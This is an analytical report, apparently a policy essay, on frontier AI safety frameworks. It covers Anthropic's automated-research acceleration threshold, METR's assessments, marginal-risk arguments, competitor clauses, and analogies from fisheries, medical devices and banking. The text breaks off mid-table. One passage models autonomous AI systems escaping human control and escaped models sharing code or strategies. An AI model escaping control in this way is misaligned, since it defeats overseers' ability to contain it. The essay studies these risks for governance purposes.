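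METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

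Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The October 26 version of its prospectus warned that the company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2 Anthropic added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced in another amendment that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

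The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said Anthropic believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect its next models to double the pace even if its current one has not. But they show that the threshold is awkward to apply to a single model, because progress is a change from one model to the next and a system card describes only one.

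Counting expectations lets a company add safeguards earlier, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after researchers have finished the work that caused it. But it leaves outsiders with little to check. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic also removed forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public assessment.

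### What the determination requires

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- pursue ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- improve its own testing until it finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do

None of these plans requires slower development, although the policy allows the company to pause. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a state-backed group could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. After the determination, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

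The policy is unclear about whether the determination triggered the stronger duties. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the threshold is met only because of future models, Anthropic could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the review is not yet required. METR's review of the August report shows that the company may invite an outside review anyway.

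Another commitment could apply sooner, because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic would have to delay development until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, but only if clear evidence showed that no competitor would soon have such a model. That would be hard to establish while rivals keep their strongest models secret.

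### Has the pace doubled, and did AI double it?

The most direct evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9.

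METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

That conclusion depends on how strictly one applies both baselines. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so the new pace is only 1.6 times what it would have been without AI. With the same 80 percent share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double what Anthropic could have expected without AI. That figure is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. Anthropic may still have been right to expect a doubling,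 particularly since METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a return to the old pace. Adding METR's data on internal models makes that pattern much less likely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. If so, a larger model accounts for part of the apparent speed-up, and the lasting acceleration is less than a factor of 1.9.

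A more serious rival explanation is that Anthropic gained late from a method that OpenAI had adopted earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale training in reasoning caused both increases, each company had one speed-up, and Anthropic's is weak evidence about the effect of AI doing research. METR's estimate of 1.4 when it included models from all developers fits this account, though METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

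Coding tools in 2024 were probably too weak to have caused that year's episode, so pace alone is an unreliable test. A threshold based only on historical rates would include such a case, but Anthropic's would probably exclude it because it requires a plausible link to automation.

An industry-wide trend can accelerate even when no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd uses revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. The industry's best score can likewise start rising faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

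### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen roughly seven times faster since early 2026, which is a much sharper break. The company tested 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

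According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use loss to help set common limits on their progress. Measuring loss on a fixed set of text makes old and new models easy to compare, but loss and capability can change at different rates. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general capability indices do not show the break seen in OpenAI's perplexity trend. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model does not always produce an equally large gain in its final answers. A threshold of twice the old pace would have been crossed several times over on one measure of OpenAI's models but not on another.

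The break may also have little to do with automated research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and then use computing power it had been unable to use before. If so, the years before 2026 are an unusually slow baseline, and some of the later progress came from research done in those years. Averaging over the stall and the recovery would give a smaller acceleration.

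None of these records isolates AI's contribution, because nobody can observe the same company over the same months without AI. A company could randomly assign research projects to teams with and without AI, but it would face the same reluctance METR met among programmers, and the teams would share knowledge. As the last period without much AI help recedes, estimates of what people would have achieved without AI will depend more on modeling and less on observation.

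The explanations predict different trends. A one-time gain from reasoning training or repaired pretraining should leave progress faster but steady, while progress should keep accelerating if each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. Another year of data could help distinguish them, but a company that waited for it could lose the early warning the threshold is supposed to give.

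## Is a model acceptable if it adds little to the risk that already exists?

A company may conclude that its new model could help someone make a weapon and still release it, because rivals' models already offer much the same help. Several of the largest developers have written some form of this marginal-risk argument into their safety frameworks. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk one release adds. It is harder to defend as a way to decide whether that risk is acceptable, because the answer then depends on how rivals and people who misuse models respond, and on how many companies make the same argument.

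### The argument and its best case

The argument has four steps:

1. A company should judge a release by what it changes.
2. If the company held back, other models and tools would still pose some risk.
3. The release would add only a little to that risk.
4. A small enough addition is acceptable, or at least does not justify expensive safeguards.

Let R₀ be the probability of a catastrophe in some period if a company withholds its model, and R₁ the probability if it releases the model. An absolute limit L requires R₁ ≤ L, while a marginal limit m requires R₁ − R₀ ≤ m. Suppose L is 5 percent, m is half a percentage point, and other companies have already pushed R₀ to 8 percent. A release that raises the risk to 8.1 percent passes the marginal test and fails the absolute one. But the risk would be above 5 percent even if the company deleted its model, so the absolute test doesn't measure how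 much the company's decision changes the risk.

Differences in risk are also somewhat easier to measure than totals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London nonprofit GovAI, explains that total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. An uplift trial measures a difference directly, but only the difference in success at a task. To get from that result to R₁ − R₀, the company also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and what else might stop them, which are some of the same unknowns that make the total hard to measure.

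### From open models to rivals' models

The argument became prominent in AI policy in 2024, when governments were considering whether to restrict open-weight models. Users can remove these models' safeguards, but a determined person can also find some dangerous information with a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper found too little research to tell how much risk open models added.

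In that debate, people used the comparison to demand evidence before governments restricted anyone. Companies now use it to make decisions about their own models, and they choose the baseline themselves.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes the main choice, which is between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by including only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The name "pre-AI" is loose, since GPT-4 came out in 2023, but that baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline moves with every dangerous release.

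Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied. A reader told that a model adds little risk may therefore not know what the company compared it with. Alaga and Chen also warn that under post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* gives the case for each approach. A fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment. A baseline that includes current models can reflect such changes but also allows baseline drift, which the forum calls "risk creep".

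A company can use both a fixed and a current baseline in one policy. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but allowed the company to consider competitors when deciding which safeguards to require. OpenAI similarly compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, but the internal group that reviews its safeguards also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". A company can therefore classify a model as dangerous by an old baseline and still decide, by a current one, that it needs less protection.

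### The clauses about competitors

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. This comparison affects different decisions at different companies. The table uses Anthropic's current policy and, for the other companies, the versions in that review.

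| Company and version | What can depend on other developers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it commits to the strictest safeguards it recommends |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether it may lower the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | How strongly it secures a model |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the highest risk level |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much dangerous capability a model adds |
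| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches a danger threshold |

The first three companies can give a dangerous model less protection if a rival's protection is weak. The other three can decide not to classify a new model as dangerous because of a rival's model.

These clauses have changed quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had no such clause until April 2025. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025. In September, it removed a sentence that made its adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopted similar rules, but kept the narrower provision about security.

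Meta's rule reserves the highest risk level for models that "uniquely enable" an attack. If an attack requires at least one of two equally dangerous models, neither model qualifies, because the attacker could use the other.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected the worker, the other four would still have caused the disease. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though together they caused all the harm. Some courts would hold them all liable. An AI company that weakens its safeguards because of a competitor might also struggle to claim that a risk was unforeseeable, because it had already installed protection against it.

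### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the two danger levels in its framework, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
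- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition means that OpenAI can weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's, but can never be the first to weaken them. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of misuse attempts and the rival's stop 50 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to 51 percent. If every developer made and kept this promise, none of them could start a decline. But a single developer that didn't could start one, and all the others could then lower their safeguards toward its level.

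A company cannot easily confirm that a rival has weaker safeguards. Companies struggle even to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues point out that a rival's published results may exaggerate what its model can do or come from tests that are not comparable. The rival may also keep some safeguards secret. A company that overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards will be too ready to lower its own. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely, since safeguards take time and money.

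In principle, other companies' weak safeguards could also influence an OpenAI release without OpenAI using this clause, which requires it to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. Its internal reviewers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much that affected a decision.

All of this may change as OpenAI rewrites the framework.

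### Anthropic's change of commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

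Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was already conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors fell short. But strict safeguards were the default. For future, more dangerous models, Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

The two defaults might produce similar results if Anthropic had perfect information about its competitors. When Anthropic was unsure about them, the old policy kept the strict safeguards in place, but the new one lets it use the weaker ones. Such doubt is likely to be common, since Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not know enough to determine whether a condition applies.

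Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

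Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

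The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to maintain a commitment the company would not honor. They reacted negatively at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and agreed to publish more about its risks.

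Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. If all competitors with highly capable models can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own models until it can. But this commitment requires strong evidence about every such competitor, so one careless rival would release Anthropic from it. If even one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay its models.

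The policy also sets conditions for using the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it has to publish

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

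The company must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report when the argument that a model adds little risk plays a "major role" in a decision, though the policy does not define "major". Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

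These conditions make the argument easier for outsiders to criticize, but they set no maximum for total risk. Anthropic could report a very high absolute risk, obtain both approvals and proceed. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same public reaction as deploying a model in breach of a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return.

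Anthropic's definition of the argument is also questionable because it compares the company's risk with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which depend partly on what Anthropic does. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match a new Anthropic commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Rivals that copy good safeguards may also copy weaker ones. An estimate of R₀ should therefore include how rivals would respond if Anthropic held back.

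### Does the total stay the same?

Suppose misusers split evenly among four equally capable models, and each model's safeguards stop 90 percent of their attempts. One company then weakens its safeguards until they stop only 50 percent. The other three companies can keep theirs at 90 percent or lower them to 60 percent, which is still more protective than the first company's. The table uses these invented figures to show what share of all attempts succeeds.

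| Misusers who switch to the weakest model | The other three keep their safeguards | The other three lower them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42.5% |
| Half | 35% | about 46% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The marginal-risk argument holds in the last row, where every misuser has already moved to the model with the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards on other models prevent no misuse. If no misusers switch models, lowering the other models' safeguards more than doubles the number of successful attempts.

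Misusers can switch to the riskiest model only if they know which one it is. Williams and colleagues question whether they do, because information about dangerous capabilities is often not public and a famous model may attract people who have never heard of a riskier one. Switching between two chatbots is probably easy, but running an open-weight model can require expensive hardware and technical skill. A state-backed team would manage, but a novice might stay with a familiar product.

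Misusers who have found the least protected model may still benefit from another. One model might be better at planning an experiment and another at writing the software for it, so someone could do more harm with both. Williams and colleagues think a second poorly protected model would probably offer some additional help. A company can't rule this out by comparing overall capability, because two models with the same average score can have different strengths.

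For harms that occur in ordinary use, such as dangerous medical advice, the number of users matters more than whether anyone switches models. Suppose a poorly protected model causes serious harm once in every million conversations. If one company's model has ten million conversations a day, it causes about ten such cases a day. Even though that risk already exists, a second company with as many conversations would add almost ten more cases a day by lowering its safeguards to the same level, assuming its old safeguards prevented nearly all of them.

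Accidents involving autonomous systems can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent.

With ten such models it is about 9.6 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may share the same flaws. If all of them would fail under exactly the same conditions, the total would stay at 1 percent no matter how many companies released one. The true figure is probably between these extremes, unless the models make each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues mention that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, and the chance of a catastrophe could then rise faster than the simple sum.

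The premise is therefore most plausible for expert misusers who know the available models and can easily switch. Even for these users, the company has to show that its model would give them nothing extra.

### Sudden and slow erosion

Comparing risk with competitors could lower safety standards through a race to the bottom, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible company then effectively sets the standard for everyone. In the table above, the first company's decision alone raises the success rate from 10 to 20 percent if nobody switches, but the reaction of the other three raises it to 42.5 percent.

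Risk can also accumulate slowly, without such a break. Suppose a rule accepts any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 5 percent, and each new model raises it by 4 percent.

| Releases | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4% | +4% |
| 2 | +4% | +8% |
| 5 | +4% | +22% |
| 10 | +4% | +48% |

If each release raises the risk by 4 percent, then after ten releases the risk is 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.48, times what it was. All ten pass with a post-AI baseline, but the second fails if the baseline is fixed at the start. The increases also come faster as more companies release models. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 1 percent a month, it more than triples in a year.

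OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions deal better with sudden erosion than with slow accumulation. A company that visibly drops a safeguard because of a rival would have to acknowledge it or explain its reasoning. When risk accumulates slowly, each model can have the same protection as the last and be slightly more capable, so the company has no adjustment to announce.

Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed unless someone tracks the total. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers usually decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and their frameworks often don't explain how to combine several risks even for a single model. Adding risks across companies would be harder still, because no developer has all the necessary information.

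The evidence for either kind of erosion is still mostly theoretical. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, had not yet arisen. The clauses show what companies would be willing to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of safeguards they actually lowered. But slow accumulation would be hard to recognize, since each decision would have looked minor.

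### The European rule for similar models

The EU also allows companies to compare a new model with an older one, but under tighter conditions. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk, the developer can skip some demanding work on that risk, such as evaluations by independent outsiders. METR's template safety framework (2025), which is based mainly on the Code, has a separate section for this comparison within risk assessment.

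A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer has to know its design, capabilities and safeguards well, and must have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
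- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

Under this rule, the older model must be acceptable before anyone can use it for comparison. The competitor clauses, by contrast, apply when the other model has inadequate protection. A developer would also struggle to use a rival's closed model as a reference, because developers rarely know enough about such models.

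The Code still leaves some room for drift, because developers may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, these increases could accumulate like the 4 percent steps. The Code appears to prevent this by requiring a reference model to have completed a full assessment, which a model that took the lighter route has not done. This protection is weaker for models from before July 2025, because they can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment.

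Williams and colleagues think the Code lets a company consider similar open-weight models when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft. That makes sense, since stealing a model achieves little if a similar one is free to download. But they find it unclear whether a company may also use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against misuse and accidents.

### Should companies use marginal risk at all?

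Some critics reject the argument altogether. They point out that a laboratory with poor security could not excuse a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a pandemic by showing that another laboratory was just as careless. Williams and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Other fields sometimes accept comparisons with existing risk. European transport, for example, has a rule that a new system must be at least as good as existing ones. In biosecurity, people may consider it less risky for another laboratory to study a virus that many already handle than to create a new virus. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, so someone outside the laboratory can check the comparison and limit the total risk, whereas AI companies mostly make the comparison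 themselves.

Critics also point out that there are only a few frontier developers, so each one's share of the risk can't be very small. The calculation below assumes five developers that are equally and independently likely to cause a catastrophe.

| Total risk | Each developer's own risk | Total if one stops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 8.1% | 1.9 points |
| 90% | 36.9% | 84.2% | 5.8 points |

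A developer that stops removes about a fifth of the total risk (1.9 points) when the total is 10 percent, but only about a fifteenth (5.8 points) when it is 90 percent, because one of the other four would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. At 90 percent, a developer with more than a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe could truthfully claim that it adds less than six points. As the danger grows, each developer can attribute a larger share of it to the others. Yet even 1.9 points would be far more risk than people accept from an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

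Defenders can accept all of this and still ask what a single company should do. If the total risk is 90 percent and one developer stops, the world is still in great danger and may have lost a company that took safety seriously. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on this possibility and on the claim that a company at the frontier can improve safety research and regulation enough to outweigh the risk it adds. That claim could be true, but it is about benefits, so a company would need evidence that its presence makes others safer, not just evidence that its marginal risk is small.

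The critics answer that developers should coordinate, since all of them would be safer if all held back. Companies may need legal permission to do so, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a US antitrust waiver for this. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole frontier together. If governments could slow it, a company could no longer treat the risk from its rivals as unavoidable, and the second step of the marginal-risk argument would fail.

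## What happened in other fields that judged the new by the old?

Fisheries scientists, medical regulators, bank supervisors, railway engineers and meteorologists compared the new with the old long before AI companies did. The comparison let standards slip unnoticed for years in some fields and made them stricter in others. The results depended mostly on what people compared against and whether anyone kept a record of the starting point.

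### Fisheries and the forgotten starting point

In a 1995 essay, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, so its baseline was lower. If stocks halve during each of three successive careers, every generation correctly reports a loss of 50 percent, but the total loss is 87.5 percent.

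Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured the effect by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Longer careers offer more chances of a record day, which would explain some gap but could hardly explain a 25-fold difference.

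Interviews in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, suggest that people can also forget that a loss happened at all. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 percent of older beach seine fishers, who haul in nets from the shore, recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Fish that earlier fishers ignored or used as bait had become the main catch.

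Officials who set AI policy run a similar risk if they treat last year's models as the ordinary state of the world. But the AI frontier moves in months, so the same people live through several shifts in one job, and generational turnover can't be the cause. They are more likely to lose track because their rules and tests refer to the latest models. They also have much better records, because AI developers have dated test results, while Pauly had to argue that scientists should treat old anecdotes as data.

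### Medical devices and the chain of comparisons

Nearly all medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The law, as quoted in FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* (2019), requires the two to have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology if the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one and raises no different questions of safety.

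The predicate may have reached the market the same way, by comparison with a still older device. These chains can go back to devices from before 1976, when Congress created the system. Many of those devices have never been reviewed for safety.

One chain ended in a well-known failure, DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal head moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008. According to Innolitics' *K080991*, a copy of the clearance record, the implant's predicate was DePuy's own ASR cup, which the FDA had cleared in 2005. Innolitics' *K040627* lists that cup's predicates as DePuy's Pinnacle metal-on-metal line, a system from its rival Wright Medical, and the head and sleeves of a third implant.

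*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the full chain of earlier devices behind DePuy's ASR XL. The chain runs back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components. DePuy did not have to run a clinical study of the ASR XL. Two months after its clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery with the device. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery within five years at about 13 percent, more than four times the figure for all hip implants (Ardaugh et al., 2013). DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

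Even if every comparison in a long chain is honest, the first and last devices can differ a great deal, because small differences between each device and its predicate can add up. Manufacturers can also claim equivalence to pieces of several devices, even if nobody has ever used those pieces together. And a predicate may itself have failed. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found that the maker had misbranded it.

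Poor testing added to the problem. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips, which had worn down more than the laboratory tests submitted before clearance predicted. Since 2016, manufacturers of these implants have needed full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. No metal-on-metal total hip replacement on the US market has that approval.

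Surgical meshes show a pattern similar to the hip's. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, including one from before 1976 with 183. Most of the 11 had no public summary, and none of the summaries that existed contained clinical data.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) tested whether devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. It first examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The paper also compared devices that relied on such a predicate with matched devices that did not, and found that the first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall, with a plausible range of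 3.6 to 11.4.

That is a strong association, but it doesn't prove that the comparison caused the failures, since some product types may be riskier than others. The study also used a narrow measure of failure that would not have counted the ASR XL, whose recall was only Class II, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011).

Recall rates also don't show that full approval works better. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, the chance of a recall within nine years was 32 percent for devices with full approval and 12.6 percent for 510(k) devices. But full approval is meant for the most dangerous devices, so we would expect more of them to be recalled however good the review was.

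The FDA has since added a route with fixed performance criteria. For certain well-understood devices, a manufacturer can show that its product meets performance levels the agency has published, instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The FDA lists ten device types, including surgical sutures, fracture plates and daily-wear soft contact lenses. The manufacturer still has to name a predicate to show that the new device has the same purpose and raises no new kind of safety question.

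Published criteria break the chain of comparisons, because the hundredth suture has to meet the same standard as the first. But the FDA bases those criteria on the performance of devices already on the market, so if existing sutures were poor, the criteria could be poor too. Like a baseline fixed at a past date, the criteria prevent further drift but don't correct earlier drift. They also suit only products whose failures people already understand, and it is doubtful that frontier AI is one of them.

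The FDA has drafted general guidance on predicates, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, which favors those without design-related recalls. The draft is not binding, and FDA staff have explained that it would not change the legal standard.

The closest AI equivalent is the reference-model rule in the EU's Code of Practice. It prevents long chains of comparisons, but its exception for models released before July 2025 has the same weakness as letting pre-1976 medical devices into the system without a review.

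The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, a new hip is supposed to do the same job as the old one, so differences arise by accident, while AI developers deliberately make each model more capable than the last. Drift could therefore be much faster in AI. Second, surgeons' registries identified the problem with the ASR XL by tracking thousands of operations, but nobody can wait for a five-year failure rate on an AI model if the failure would be a pandemic.

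### Banks that grow together

Bank supervisors have a relative threshold in its purest form. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from many countries, developed a score for how much a bank's failure would damage the world's financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March, sets out the American version. The score uses 12 indicators, such as a bank's size and its activity across borders:

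score = 10,000 × the sum of wᵢ × (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's amount on an indicator, Xᵢ is the global total and wᵢ is the indicator's weight. A bank with a score of 130 or more counts as globally important and must hold extra capital to absorb losses. Since the score measures shares, it stays the same if every bank doubles in size.

American banks that score above 130 must also calculate a second score, known as method 2. It uses most of the same indicators but multiplies them by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a global total. The bank must then meet the larger of the two capital surcharges. For scores from 130 to 229, the surcharge is 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Each further 100 points adds half a percentage point, with larger increases for the highest method 1 scores.

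Suppose a bank holds 2 percent of the global total on every indicator, which gives it 200 points under method 1. Suppose it also has 200 points under method 2, 40 of them from its reliance on short-term borrowing. The current rule measures that borrowing relative to the bank's assets, so those 40 points don't change when the whole bank grows.

| What happens | Method 1 | Surcharge | Method 2 | Surcharge |
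|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1.0% | 200 | 1.0% |
| Every bank doubles | 200 | 1.0% | 360 | 2.0% |
| Only this bank doubles | 392 | 2.0% | 360 | 2.0% |
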